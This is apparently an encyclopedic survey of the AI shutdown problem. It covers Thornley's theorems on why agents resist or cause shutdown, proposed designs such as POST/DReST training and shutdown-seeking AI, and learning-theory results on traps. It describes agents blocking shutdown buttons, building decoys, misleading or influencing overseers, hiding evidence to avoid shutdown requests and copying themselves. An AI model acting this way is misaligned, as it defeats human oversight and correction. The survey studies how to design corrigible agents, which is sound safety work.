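Thornley considers an agent in a "shutdown-influencing state", where it can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press (Prevent) or try to cause one (Cause). Suppose the probability of a press is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it chooses Prevent and 0.9 if it chooses Cause. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down immediately and gets the pressed lottery, P. Otherwise it keeps running and gets the unpressed lottery, U. Its choice affects only the probabilities of these two results.

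The First Theorem has six axioms. In the table, X ≽ Y means the agent finds X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X to Y, and X ~ Y means it is indifferent between them.

| Axiom | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Other available options do not affect the agent's preference between two lotteries | If X ≽ Y in one set of options, then X ≽ Y in every set |
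| Transitivity | Preferences form consistent chains | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Better Chances (monotonicity) | Preferring X to Y goes together with preferring a higher chance of X instead of Y | For p > q, X ≻ Y exactly when pX + (1 − p)Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Y |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries changes nothing | If X ~ Y, then for example 0.1X + 0.4Y + 0.5Z ~ 0.3X + 0.2Y + 0.5Z |
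| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what would follow each action and judges the action by that lottery | Prevent gives 0.1P + 0.9U |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere, they are equally good | (Prevent, rest) ~ (Leave, rest) ~ (Cause, rest) |

Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another. The theorem then states that an agent satisfying all six axioms chooses Prevent whenever it prefers U to P, and Cause whenever it prefers P to U.

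### Why the agent chooses Prevent

Let U be worth 10 and P be worth 2. Then

- Leave: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6
- Prevent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2
- Cause: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The numbers are only illustrative. Under Better Chances, an agent that prefers U to P at all also prefers a 0.9 chance of U to a 0.5 chance. If the two values were reversed, the same axiom would make it choose Cause.

The other axioms handle a complication. Trajectories include the agent's own actions, so running on after Prevent is not quite the same outcome as running on after Leave. Let P′ and U′ be the lotteries after Prevent, and P and U those after Leave. The proof then takes this form:

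0.1P′ + 0.9U′ ~ 0.1P + 0.9U ≻ 0.5P + 0.5U

The indifference on the left follows from the two indifference axioms, and the strict preference follows from Better Chances. Transitivity combines these two preference relations, and Backward Induction identifies the two ends with Prevent and Leave. Option Set Independence ensures that the preferences used in these steps hold in the actual choice.

Better Chances is closely related to first-order stochastic dominance. Lottery A dominates lottery B in this sense if, for every level x,

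Pr(A gives at least x) ≥ Pr(B gives at least x)

and the inequality is strict for some x. Both Prevent and Leave are certain to give at least 2, but the chance of getting 10 is 0.9 with Prevent and 0.5 with Leave. Prevent therefore dominates Leave, and every utility function that ranks 10 above 2 gives Prevent the higher expected utility. An agent only has to respect dominance to choose Prevent here, which is much less than maximising the expected value of a particular utility function.

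Better Chances requires more than respecting dominance when U or P is itself a gamble. For example, suppose an agent follows Buchak's risk-weighted rule with squared probabilities. U gives 0 or 20 with equal probability, which the agent values at 5, and P gives 4.9 for certain, so it prefers U to P. But if a press has probability 0.9 when the agent leaves the button alone and 0.5 when it tries to prevent one, it values Leave at 4.46 and Prevent at 3.70, because mixing the two lotteries adds risk. The agent therefore respects dominance but violates Better Chances. It still isn't safe, because it values a certain press at 4.9, more than leaving the button alone, and so presses the button if that makes a press certain.

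The theorem also requires the strict preference in Thornley's monotonicity axiom. Thorstad restates the axiom with "at least as good" instead. An agent that judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome satisfies this weaker version and Thornley's other five axioms. But all three actions in the example might lead to P, so this agent values each at 2 and has no reason to prefer Prevent.

### What completeness and patience add

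The First Theorem applies only if the agent prefers U to P or P to U. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It assumes Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness (the agent can compare every pair of lotteries). If such an agent has no preference between X and Y, then anything better than one is also better than the other, and anything worse than one is also worse than the other. Completeness implies that the agent is indifferent between X and Y, and transitivity then implies that it ranks both the same way against any other lottery.

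Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in a short or a long trajectory and always prefers more facts when the length is the same. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one, it must prefer 3 facts in a long trajectory to 3 in a short one. Each short trajectory can be exactly as good as at most one long one, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 short–long pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one trajectory to the other, and by the First Theorem it would try to prevent or cause a press whenever it had to choose between the two.

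Interfering with a button usually takes time and resources, which the First Theorem does not account for. The Third Theorem concerns whether an agent would spend them. It represents a trajectory as a list of utilities, one per time step, and assumes Option Set Independence, transitivity, completeness and Pareto Indifference, which means that two trajectories are equally good if they have the same utility at each step and the same shutdown time. It also assumes that the agent is patient, meaning it is willing to give up some utility now for more later.

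Suppose the agent prefers (9, 12) to (10, 10), and (10, 10) to (11, 8). By completeness, it can compare (10, 10) with (10, shutdown):

- If (10, 10) is at least as good, then by transitivity the agent prefers (9, 12) to (10, shutdown). It gives up 1 at the first step to keep running at the second.
- If (10, shutdown) is better, the agent also prefers it to (11, 8). It gives up 1 at the first step to be shut down at the second.

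The theorem states that the same holds for every such trade that a patient agent would accept. More patient agents make larger sacrifices. An agent with a discount rate of 0.9 would give up as much as 8.1 units of utility now for 9 extra units at the next step, while one with a discount rate of 0.4 would give up at most 3.6. Thornley concludes that designers face a trade-off, because agents generally have to be patient to be useful.

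The theorem covers only outcomes that are certain, and the reward for staying on in the first case is 12, not 10. An agent indifferent between (10, 10) and (10, shutdown) would give up nothing to avoid shutdown if staying on gave it only 10 later. How often agents will have opportunities for worthwhile interference depends on their environment.

### What it costs to reject an axiom

All three theorems apply only to agents that satisfy their axioms. They do not show that any AI system does, and an agent that violates an axiom may leave its shutdown button alone. Thornley uses the theorems to search for designs, asking whether developers could train a useful agent to violate a given condition and whether the violation would keep the agent shutdownable. After a first look, Thornley finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

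| Condition rejected | An agent without it | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Values shutdown according to what it could have earned by running, as with Soares and colleagues' correction | Has no reason to maintain the button, and presses it after bad news |
| Transitivity | Prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X | May pay for a series of swaps that returns it to where it began, and could still resist shutdown |
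| Better Chances | Looks only at the worst outcome | Does not prefer a 99% chance of success to a 1% chance, and still chooses Prevent if that makes a press impossible |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Is indifferent between two outcomes but likes tossing a coin between them | No clear link to safe behaviour |
| Backward Induction | Does not think even one step ahead | Can hardly pursue goals competently |
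| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Dislikes interfering with the button | The dislike may be too narrow or too weak |
| Patience | Cares mostly about the next step | Is less useful, and still interferes when it is cheap to do so |
| Completeness | Has no preference between some trajectories | Thornley's own proposal, which also has to work under uncertainty |

The most obvious option is to train the agent to dislike manipulating the button. Thornley worries that the agent could learn to avoid only the ways of blocking the button that its developers tested, and later find another. It might build a decoy button, use misleading arguments to dissuade people from pressing the real one, or make copies of itself that ignore the button.

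The aversion must also be strong enough. In the example, Prevent improves on Leave by 3.2, so an aversion worth 5 keeps the agent from interfering. If the agent then finds an opportunity that raises the value of U from 10 to 100, Prevent improves on Leave by 39.2, and the same aversion no longer stops it. Developers who test the agent only on ordinary tasks would not see this failure.

### What changes when somebody asks the agent to shut down

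Thorstad objects that the agent in Thornley's model decides what to do before anybody has asked it to shut down. An agent might prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop once somebody asks, just as Thorstad's dog wants to eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human can request shutdown.

A request can change the agent's beliefs, as in the off-switch game. Suppose that after a request the agent thinks continuing to run would lead to a catastrophe worth −100 with probability q, and to an outcome worth 10 otherwise. U is then worth 10 − 110q, which is less than 2 if q is above about 7%. In that case, the First Theorem implies that the agent will try to cause a press. This part of the objection is therefore compatible with the theorem and concerns how often an agent would still prefer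 U to P after a warning.

Thornley can reply that the catastrophe must be bad by the agent's own preferences. An agent that cares little about people may learn from the request that humans expect a disaster and still value U at 10. Many requests also have nothing to do with disasters. If developers want to replace a model with a newer one, q might be 1%, which leaves U at 8.9. Thorstad's argument explicitly concerns requests that would avert an existential catastrophe, whereas Thornley wants agents to shut down in ordinary cases too.

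Thorstad's other point is that a request changes the trajectories that the agent compares. An agent that respects human preferences will not be indifferent between complying with a request and defying it, even if everything that follows is the same, so it violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley's doubts about training an aversion to defying requests apply here, but Thorstad replies that developers only have to train it separately if agents are otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. That is much more extreme than failing to do exactly what people want, and Thornley's argument does not show that an agent that does the latter would also do the former.

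But a preference for complying with requests does not remove the motive to prevent them. Suppose the agent values running without a request at 10, complying with a request at 2 and defying one at 0. It shuts down whenever somebody asks, but it would give up as much as 8 to ensure that nobody asks, for instance by hiding evidence of its actions. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem rules out such behaviour. To avoid it, the agent must also care about what people would ask if they knew what it knew. Thorstad holds that anyone who assumes agents will be largely unconcerned with human preferences must defend that assumption. Thornley argues that developers cannot yet tell how general or how strong an agent's aversion to manipulation is. This disagreement is about what training produces, so the axioms cannot settle it.

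### Agents that want to be shut down

Some designs accept Thornley's theorem and make the agent prefer P to U. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. To get useful work from it, its developers might lock its shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. The goal also acts as a tripwire for dangerous abilities, because an AI that learns to hack would open the safe and shut itself down instead of using the skill against people.

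Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward than human flourishing. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips might go on using resources to check that it had made them, but an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. Training could still go wrong by making the AI value pressing the button instead of shutting down, in which case it might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it.

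Such an AI may misbehave to get its button pressed, as Soares and colleagues warned. Suppose it values immediate shutdown at 1 and has a discount rate of 0.9. Earning shutdown through an honest task that takes ten steps is worth 0.35, but behaving dangerously so that people shut it down at the next step is worth 0.9. Goldstein and Robinson suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the AI first loses most of its computing power. If this delayed full shutdown to step 20, misbehaving would be worth only 0.12. Goldstein and Robinson accept that developers may get such barriers wrong at first, but expect the failures to be safe enough to learn from. They concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, so it would not be corrigible in Soares and colleagues' broader sense.

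*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down, with a useful task as a secondary goal for when it cannot reach its shutdown button. The AI works inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments), with the button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out and reach the button, while the outer one is as strong as possible. For example, the inner sandbox could open when the AI visits a particular public website, so an AI that gained unrestricted internet access could shut down at once.

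By the Third Theorem, a patient agent that prefers shutdown will sacrifice early results to obtain it. Conitzer likewise worries that the AI could neglect its task while looking for a way out, but expects that developers could set up the incentives so that the AI soon does better by giving up the search and working on the task. People could also come to depend on an AI that one day finds its way out and stops. To reduce that risk, Conitzer suggests puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

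Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities there is a weaker set with four properties:

1. It is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI with abilities between the weaker and the dangerous set before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI will immediately escape and press the button.
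4. Developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The conclusion follows directly, because the tested AI shuts down and development stops before anybody builds the dangerous one. Conitzer regards the assumptions as very strong and uses them to show what could go wrong. AI abilities might jump past the warning stage, or the AI might delay its shutdown to finish its secondary task first. Developers might also respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and switching the AI back on, defeating the safety valve's purpose.

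## Incomplete preferences as a way round the shutdown theorems

Thornley's Second Theorem assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare every pair of options. Without completeness, an agent could care a great deal about what it achieves before shutdown and still have no preference about when shutdown happens. Thornley proposes to solve the shutdown problem by training agents of this kind.

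### Gaps and indifference

An agent that lacks a preference between X and Y may be indifferent between them or may have a preferential gap. The sweetening test distinguishes the two. A sweetening of X is any option that the agent prefers to X. An indifferent agent prefers every sweetening of X to Y, and every sweetening of Y to X. If some sweetening leaves the agent still without a preference, it has a gap. (The same test works with options that are slightly worse.)

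For example, someone who doesn't mind which of two identical cups of coffee they get will take the one that comes with a biscuit. But someone who can't decide between careers in law and music will probably still be undecided if the law firm adds $100 to the salary.

If an agent's preferences can have gaps, the limit in the Second Theorem's example of an agent that discovers facts no longer applies. The agent can lack a preference in all 36 short–long pairs, rather than at most 6, and still always prefer more facts when both options have the same length.

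### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is the number of time steps before shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

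If the agent knows exactly what each action leads to, it therefore picks a trajectory length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length. An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would often resist, but Thornley replies that real choices involve uncertainty. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero, so a competent agent gives every length a nonzero probability whichever action it takes. Resisting and allowing shutdown are then lotteries over the same lengths, with different probabilities.

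To get from preferences over trajectories to preferences over lotteries, Thornley adds conditions that competent agents should satisfy. The main one is that an agent does not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, if an ice-cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel and you have no preference between the flavours, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel.

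Together with the lack of preference between lengths, this gives a dominance principle that Thornley calls Neutrality. The agent chooses lottery X over lottery Y if

- both give positive probability to the same lengths,
- X is at least as good as Y given each of those lengths, and
- X is better than Y given at least one of them.

Thornley earlier called a similar condition Timestep Dominance. Unlike stochastic dominance, it ignores how likely each length is.

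The proof also requires that the agent has no preference between lotteries that cover different sets of lengths, even when one seems better. Suppose one option earns $3 and lasts one step, while the other earns $2 in one step with probability 2/3 and $5 in two steps otherwise. The agent prefers the first option's result in two thirds of cases and never prefers the second's. But Thornley shows that an agent that preferred the first option for this reason could also prefer A to B, B to C and so on through six options, and then prefer the sixth to A.

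### A decision about resisting shutdown

Thornley's main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. If it allows this, it makes one paperclip at the first step and then probably shuts down. If it resists, it makes none at the first step but will probably run for a second step, in which it would make two.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of running for only one step | 0.9 | 0.1 |
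| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip instead of 0 if the run is short and 3 instead of 2 if it is long, so the agent allows it. It would make the same choice even if resisting made the longer run almost certain.

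This result depends on the agent achieving less by resisting shutdown than by not resisting in a run of the same length. Thornley expects this almost always to hold, because time and energy used to resist can't also be used to make paperclips. The agent could still block shutdown by accident. If the best site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button, the agent will build there, so Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut it down.

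Another exception arises when survival is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose an agent that resisted and survived would conclude that it could make 10 paperclips at the second step instead of 2. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips if the run is short and 10 if it is long, so allowing shutdown is no longer better at both lengths. Thornley argues that the agent would resist with as little effort as possible, since surviving after a feeble attempt is even stronger evidence of power. Thornley also argues that feeble attempts would rarely succeed.

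### From Neutrality to Neutrality+

Neutrality alone leaves many ordinary decisions open. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 now or invest and earn $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance of shutdown in between. Taking the dollar is better if the agent runs for one step, and investing is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, under which the agent chooses X over Y whenever

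Σₗ uₗ(X) > Σₗ uₗ(Y)

Here uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X given that the trajectory has length l. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but Neutrality+ leaves the probabilities out. Investing scores 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests.

The sum makes sense only if utilities at different lengths are on a common scale. Thornley sets this scale using pairs of lotteries in which both lengths are equally likely. If the agent is indifferent between gaining an extra dollar in the short run and gaining one in the long run, the two dollars have the same utility. Designers can choose the exchange rate in training. If a dollar in the short run counts for 1/99 as much as one in the long run, the agent plans as if early shutdown had a fixed probability of 1%.

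The investment example shows how the proof works. X is investing, which has utilities (0, 3) at the two lengths, and Y is taking the dollar, which has utilities (1, 1).

1. Construct a lottery A with equal chances of the two lengths and utilities (0, 2.6). X is as good as A at the first length and better at the second, so by Neutrality the agent prefers X to A.
2. Move 1.3 units of utility from the long run to the short one, which gives a lottery A* with utilities (1.3, 1.3). Because the lengths are equally likely and the scale is common, the agent is indifferent between A and A*.
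3. A* is better than Y at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers A* to Y.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

The same construction works whenever X has the higher sum. It assumes transitivity, a weak form of independence, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over trajectories of a single length. The resulting agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when shutdown happens. It doesn't need to believe this, because it gives no weight to its influence over the timing.

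### Training with DReST

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents to satisfy POST with a reward function that they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row and cannot tell which round it is in. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

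where n is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total coin value that the agent can collect at the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1, so the reward falls each time the agent repeats a length.

Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent always collects the best coins for its chosen length. In the second round, it earns 0.95 if it repeats the first round's length and 1.05 if it switches. It can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't deliberately alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random. Over 64 rounds, an agent that always picks the same length earns about 19 in total, while one that picks each length with equal probability earns about 67 on average.

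Thornley and colleagues measure the results with two scores. Neutrality, in this second sense, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

neutrality = −Σₗ Pr(l) × log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, a 50/50 split gives 1 bit, a 90/10 split gives 0.47 and a certain choice gives 0. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose:

usefulness = Σₗ Pr(l) × (expected coins given l) / (most coins possible given l)

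Coins are worth less the later the agent collects them. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises total DReST reward over two or more rounds has the highest possible score on both measures.

The games are gridworlds, small mazes with coins and a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, shutdown comes after four steps, or after eight if the agent steps on the button. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 without pressing the button and 3 after pressing it. An agent that always presses the button and collects the coin worth 3 scores 1 for usefulness and 0 for neutrality. An agent that presses it half the time and always collects the best coin it can reach before shutdown scores 1 on both.

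### Results in gridworlds and a language model

The 2024 experiments used a tabular method, which stores separate action probabilities for every state, and tested agents in the gridworld where they trained. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead trained neural networks in 976 gridworlds, using two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in 200 gridworlds with new layouts. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of similar games and tested it on 1,000 new prompts with higher coin values.

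| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Tabular | DReST | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neural network (PPO) | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Neural network (PPO) | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network (A2C) | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Neural network (A2C) | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

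The DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary ones in new gridworlds, although the ordinary ones had done better in training. Cullen and colleagues suspect that learning to choose at random made the networks less likely to memorise the training layouts. The language model trained with DReST chose the best short option 564 times and the best long option 436 times.

In complicated environments, developers may not know m, the most an agent could achieve at each length, so Thornley and colleagues also tried leaving it out. Neutrality stayed above 0.5, which corresponds to an 89/11 split between the two lengths, as long as neither length's coin was worth more than ten times the other's.

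Cullen and colleagues also gave the language models 100 prompts that offered a choice between preserving human oversight and influencing a human overseer for a higher expected reward. The ordinary model chose to influence the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. This is a large drop, but an agent that satisfied Neutrality would never choose costly resistance. Since 47% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, the DReST model may have treated the question as another choice between lengths, where its training rewarded it for choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues have yet to test whether agents trained to satisfy POST also follow Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain. Even the new gridworlds are far simpler than the settings in which resistance to shutdown would matter.

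### Exploitation by sequences of trades

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends completeness by arguing that agents with incomplete preferences can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose an agent holds A and has a preferential gap between A and B, and another between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with something worse than it started with.

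In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen proposes a rule that prevents such losses, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent evaluates whole plans and considers the options it has already passed up. If it has given up A for B, it will not later accept A−.

But an agent that avoids losses in this way may start to act as if it had filled in its gaps, which is called trammelling. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* gives an example of why this could matter. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance of a press, a 0.4 chance of a poor result without a press, and a 0.2 chance of a good result without one. The agent causes a press in a quarter of the poor cases. It also prevents a press in a quarter of the cases where people would have pressed the button, and those cases end in good results instead. The chance of a press is still 0.4, but the chance of a good result has risen to 0.3,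 and people have lost some control over when the button works. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that Petersen's rule merely does all the trammelling at the start.

Thornley replied in the discussion of the shutdown post that trammelling can turn gaps into preferences but cannot reverse preferences that the agent already has. A neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to using resources to resist it. This reply addresses ordinary resistance, but the 2025 paper accepts that agents may still gain by committing themselves in advance.

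In one of Thornley's examples, a coin toss determines whether an agent can earn another $3 at the third step, if it avoids an early shutdown, or will earn nothing more. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that resists shutdown only if the $3 is available. A larger share of the longer runs would then include the $3, raising their expected total from $2.50 to $3.33, while the shorter runs would still earn $2. The agent doesn't build the robot if it costs $1. But if totals from shorter and longer runs are measured on the same scale, Neutrality+ implies that the agent would pay up to about 42 cents for it. Thornley expects such commitments to be expensive or easy to spot, because a neutral agent will not pay extra to hide them.

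### Successors without gaps

An agent that wants more paperclips might build other agents to help it, and these might resist shutdown. Thornley argues that the easiest way to make a capable helper is to copy oneself, and exact copies have the same preference gaps. The agent would probably have to train a copy to remove its gaps without damaging its abilities. It would then face its own alignment problem, and people could watch for such training more easily than for every possible form of resistance.

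This argument does not cover an agent that delegates work to another existing system with ordinary preferences. A neutral agent has no reason to spend extra resources on a helper that resists shutdown, but it also has no reason to avoid one that takes the fewest resources to use. Unlike POST, Soares and colleagues' broader definition of corrigibility requires the agent to keep such helpers under human control.

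### The cost of ignoring how long the agent runs

Thorstad argues that neutrality imposes a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail, and ignores that not paying makes jail more likely.

The usefulness score does not reflect this loss. Suppose the best coin is worth 2 if the run is short and 100 if it is long. An agent that picks between the two lengths with equal probability collects 51 on average, while an agent that always presses the button collects 100, yet both have a usefulness of 1. With only two lengths, a fully neutral agent loses at most half of what it could have collected, but with more lengths it can lose a larger share.

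Thornley replies that agents choose between trajectory lengths at random only when outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, a neutral agent can still invest for the future and protect itself from damage. POST covers only shutdown in response to a signal, so a robot that satisfies it still has reason to avoid being hit by a car.

But part of Thorstad's objection also applies under uncertainty. In an example from Thornley's paper, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing raises the chance of shutdown at the next step from 1% to 99%, and an agent that avoids shutdown earns another $100. Working is therefore worth $100 on average and stealing $3. A neutral agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether the run is short or long.

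Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but points out that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. Retraining can make theft itself unattractive, but it cannot make a neutral agent behave well in order to keep running. An agent that gave up a dollar to keep running might also give up a dollar to stop people from shutting it down.

### Ranking obedience above everything else

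Another approach, which Benavoli and colleagues propose in their 2025 paper on non-Archimedean utilities, is to rank obeying a shutdown instruction above every other goal. They add a utility for the task to a utility for how the agent responds to the instruction. The second utility has to depend on what people ask for, since they sometimes want the agent to stop and sometimes to continue. If the penalty for disobedience were finite, say 1,000, the agent would still disobey when doing so gained it more than 1,000 on the task, so they make the penalty infinitely large.

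Such preferences are lexicographic, meaning that the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers the task only to break ties. Such an ordering violates the continuity axiom, under which a small enough chance of any outcome can be outweighed. Nayebi's provably corrigible agents likewise put deference before the task reward.

Thornley's First Theorem does not assume continuity, so violating continuity is not enough to escape it. An agent that cares most about obeying instructions, and otherwise prefers to keep running, could satisfy both aims by preventing anyone from telling it to shut down. Designers would have to give the same priority to not interfering with the instruction, which means rejecting Thornley's axiom of indifference to button manipulation. Even an infinitely strong aversion to interference could be too narrow if it covers only the forms that the developers anticipated.

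Strict priority also creates a serious problem under uncertainty. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to obey a later instruction if it does a task, and a 0.9-in-a-billion chance if it does nothing. It does nothing, however valuable the task is. Almost every action changes this probability slightly, so exact ties are rare and the task hardly ever affects what the agent does. For example, the agent might spend all its time testing its microphone to reduce the chance of missing an instruction.

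Designers could instead give obedience a large finite weight. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty for disobedience is 1 million, the agent will accept up to an extra one-in-a-million chance of disobedience to gain the full reward. This makes the agent useful again, but obedience no longer has strict priority. Designers could also let the agent ignore any increase in risk below one in a million per action, but over 10,000 actions these increases could add up to an almost 1% chance of disobedience.

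## Regret bounds, irreversible mistakes and agents that ask a mentor

Most of the agents discussed so far know the outcomes of their actions, or at least have fixed probabilities for them. An agent that is still learning has to discover what its actions lead to, usually by trial and error. This works well if the agent can recover from every mistake. If it can't, the guarantees from learning theory are weaker, and many depend on a trusted mentor.

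### Bandits and regret

The simplest learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, the setting of the ε-greedy learner described earlier. In the version used here, the agent chooses one action, or arm, in each of T rounds. Each arm gives random rewards whose average the agent doesn't know. The agent has to try the arms to estimate their averages, but each round on a poor arm lowers its expected total reward.

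Regret measures that loss. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it for online learning as the gap between the total reward of an optimal policy and the total reward that the learner obtains. Regret is sublinear if

Regret(T) / T → 0 as T grows

so the average loss per round vanishes. The total loss can still grow forever. For example, √T is sublinear.

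A standard algorithm with this property is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, one version tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest score, where

score = average reward so far + √(2 ln T / n)

and n is the number of times the agent has tried that arm. The second term is a margin of error, which is large for arms the agent has rarely tried. The rule is optimistic, because it treats each arm as if it were as good as the evidence allows.

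The bound takes a few steps to derive. With two arms, the probability that a true average ever falls outside its margin is at most 4/T³, which is negligible. Otherwise, the better arm's score is at least its true average. The worse arm's score is at most its own true average plus twice the margin. The agent therefore picks the worse arm only while twice the margin is at least the gap between the two averages, which means that n is at most 8 ln T / gap². Each of these choices costs the gap, so the regret is at most about

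8 ln T / gap

If the two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the bound on total regret is 368 over 10,000 rounds and 553 over a million. The bound on average regret per round therefore falls from 0.037 to 0.0006. If the gap between the average rewards is the least favourable one for each number of rounds T, the bound on total regret grows roughly like √T.

### Mistakes the agent cannot undo

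An agent that makes √T mistakes in T rounds makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, an error rate of 1%. This low rate doesn't protect the agent if mistakes can be fatal. Even if each mistake has only a 1% chance of causing ruin, the agent survives all 100 with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over a million rounds, its error rate falls to 0.1%, but it makes 1,000 mistakes and its probability of survival falls to about 1 in 23,000.

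A trap is a state that the agent can't leave and that permanently lowers its reward. Kosoy (2019) gives a minimal example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. One action gives a reward of 1 per round and keeps the agent where it is, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both.

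The four-state example has the same structure. An agent that doesn't know the rewards of off and b can visit one of them to learn its reward, but then it can never visit the other.

Standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state or that the environment resets after each episode. Or it compares the agent only with what was still possible from its current state, so an agent in a trap incurs no further regret. According to the 2026 paper *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, which uses a form of the first assumption, learning an optimal policy online becomes feasible if some policy can visit all the states infinitely often. Kosoy points out that algorithms with sublinear regret across sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

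### Exploring until destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result, though for a goal that is easier to meet than sublinear regret. Their agents face environments that can depend on the whole history, with rewards between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, the value of its policy approaches the best value attainable from its current position. This goal is easier to meet because it does not count what the agent has already lost.

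The theorem also needs a "No Heaven" assumption, which rules out the agent's value approaching the value of receiving maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, for any event, the probability is 1 that it either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps finding itself in some recognisable situation from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

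Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would normally have that ability.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything infinitely often:

1. Suppose a situation recurs forever, but the agent tries some plan there only nine times.
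2. Imagine an environment that behaves just like the real one until the tenth attempt, and then gives maximal reward forever.
3. A computer could simulate this environment, so the agent has to become optimal in it. But it never makes the tenth attempt, so it never discovers the difference and keeps falling short of the maximum.
4. This contradicts asymptotic optimality, so the agent must make a tenth attempt, and likewise an eleventh, and so on.

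If each attempt at one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the probability of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows.

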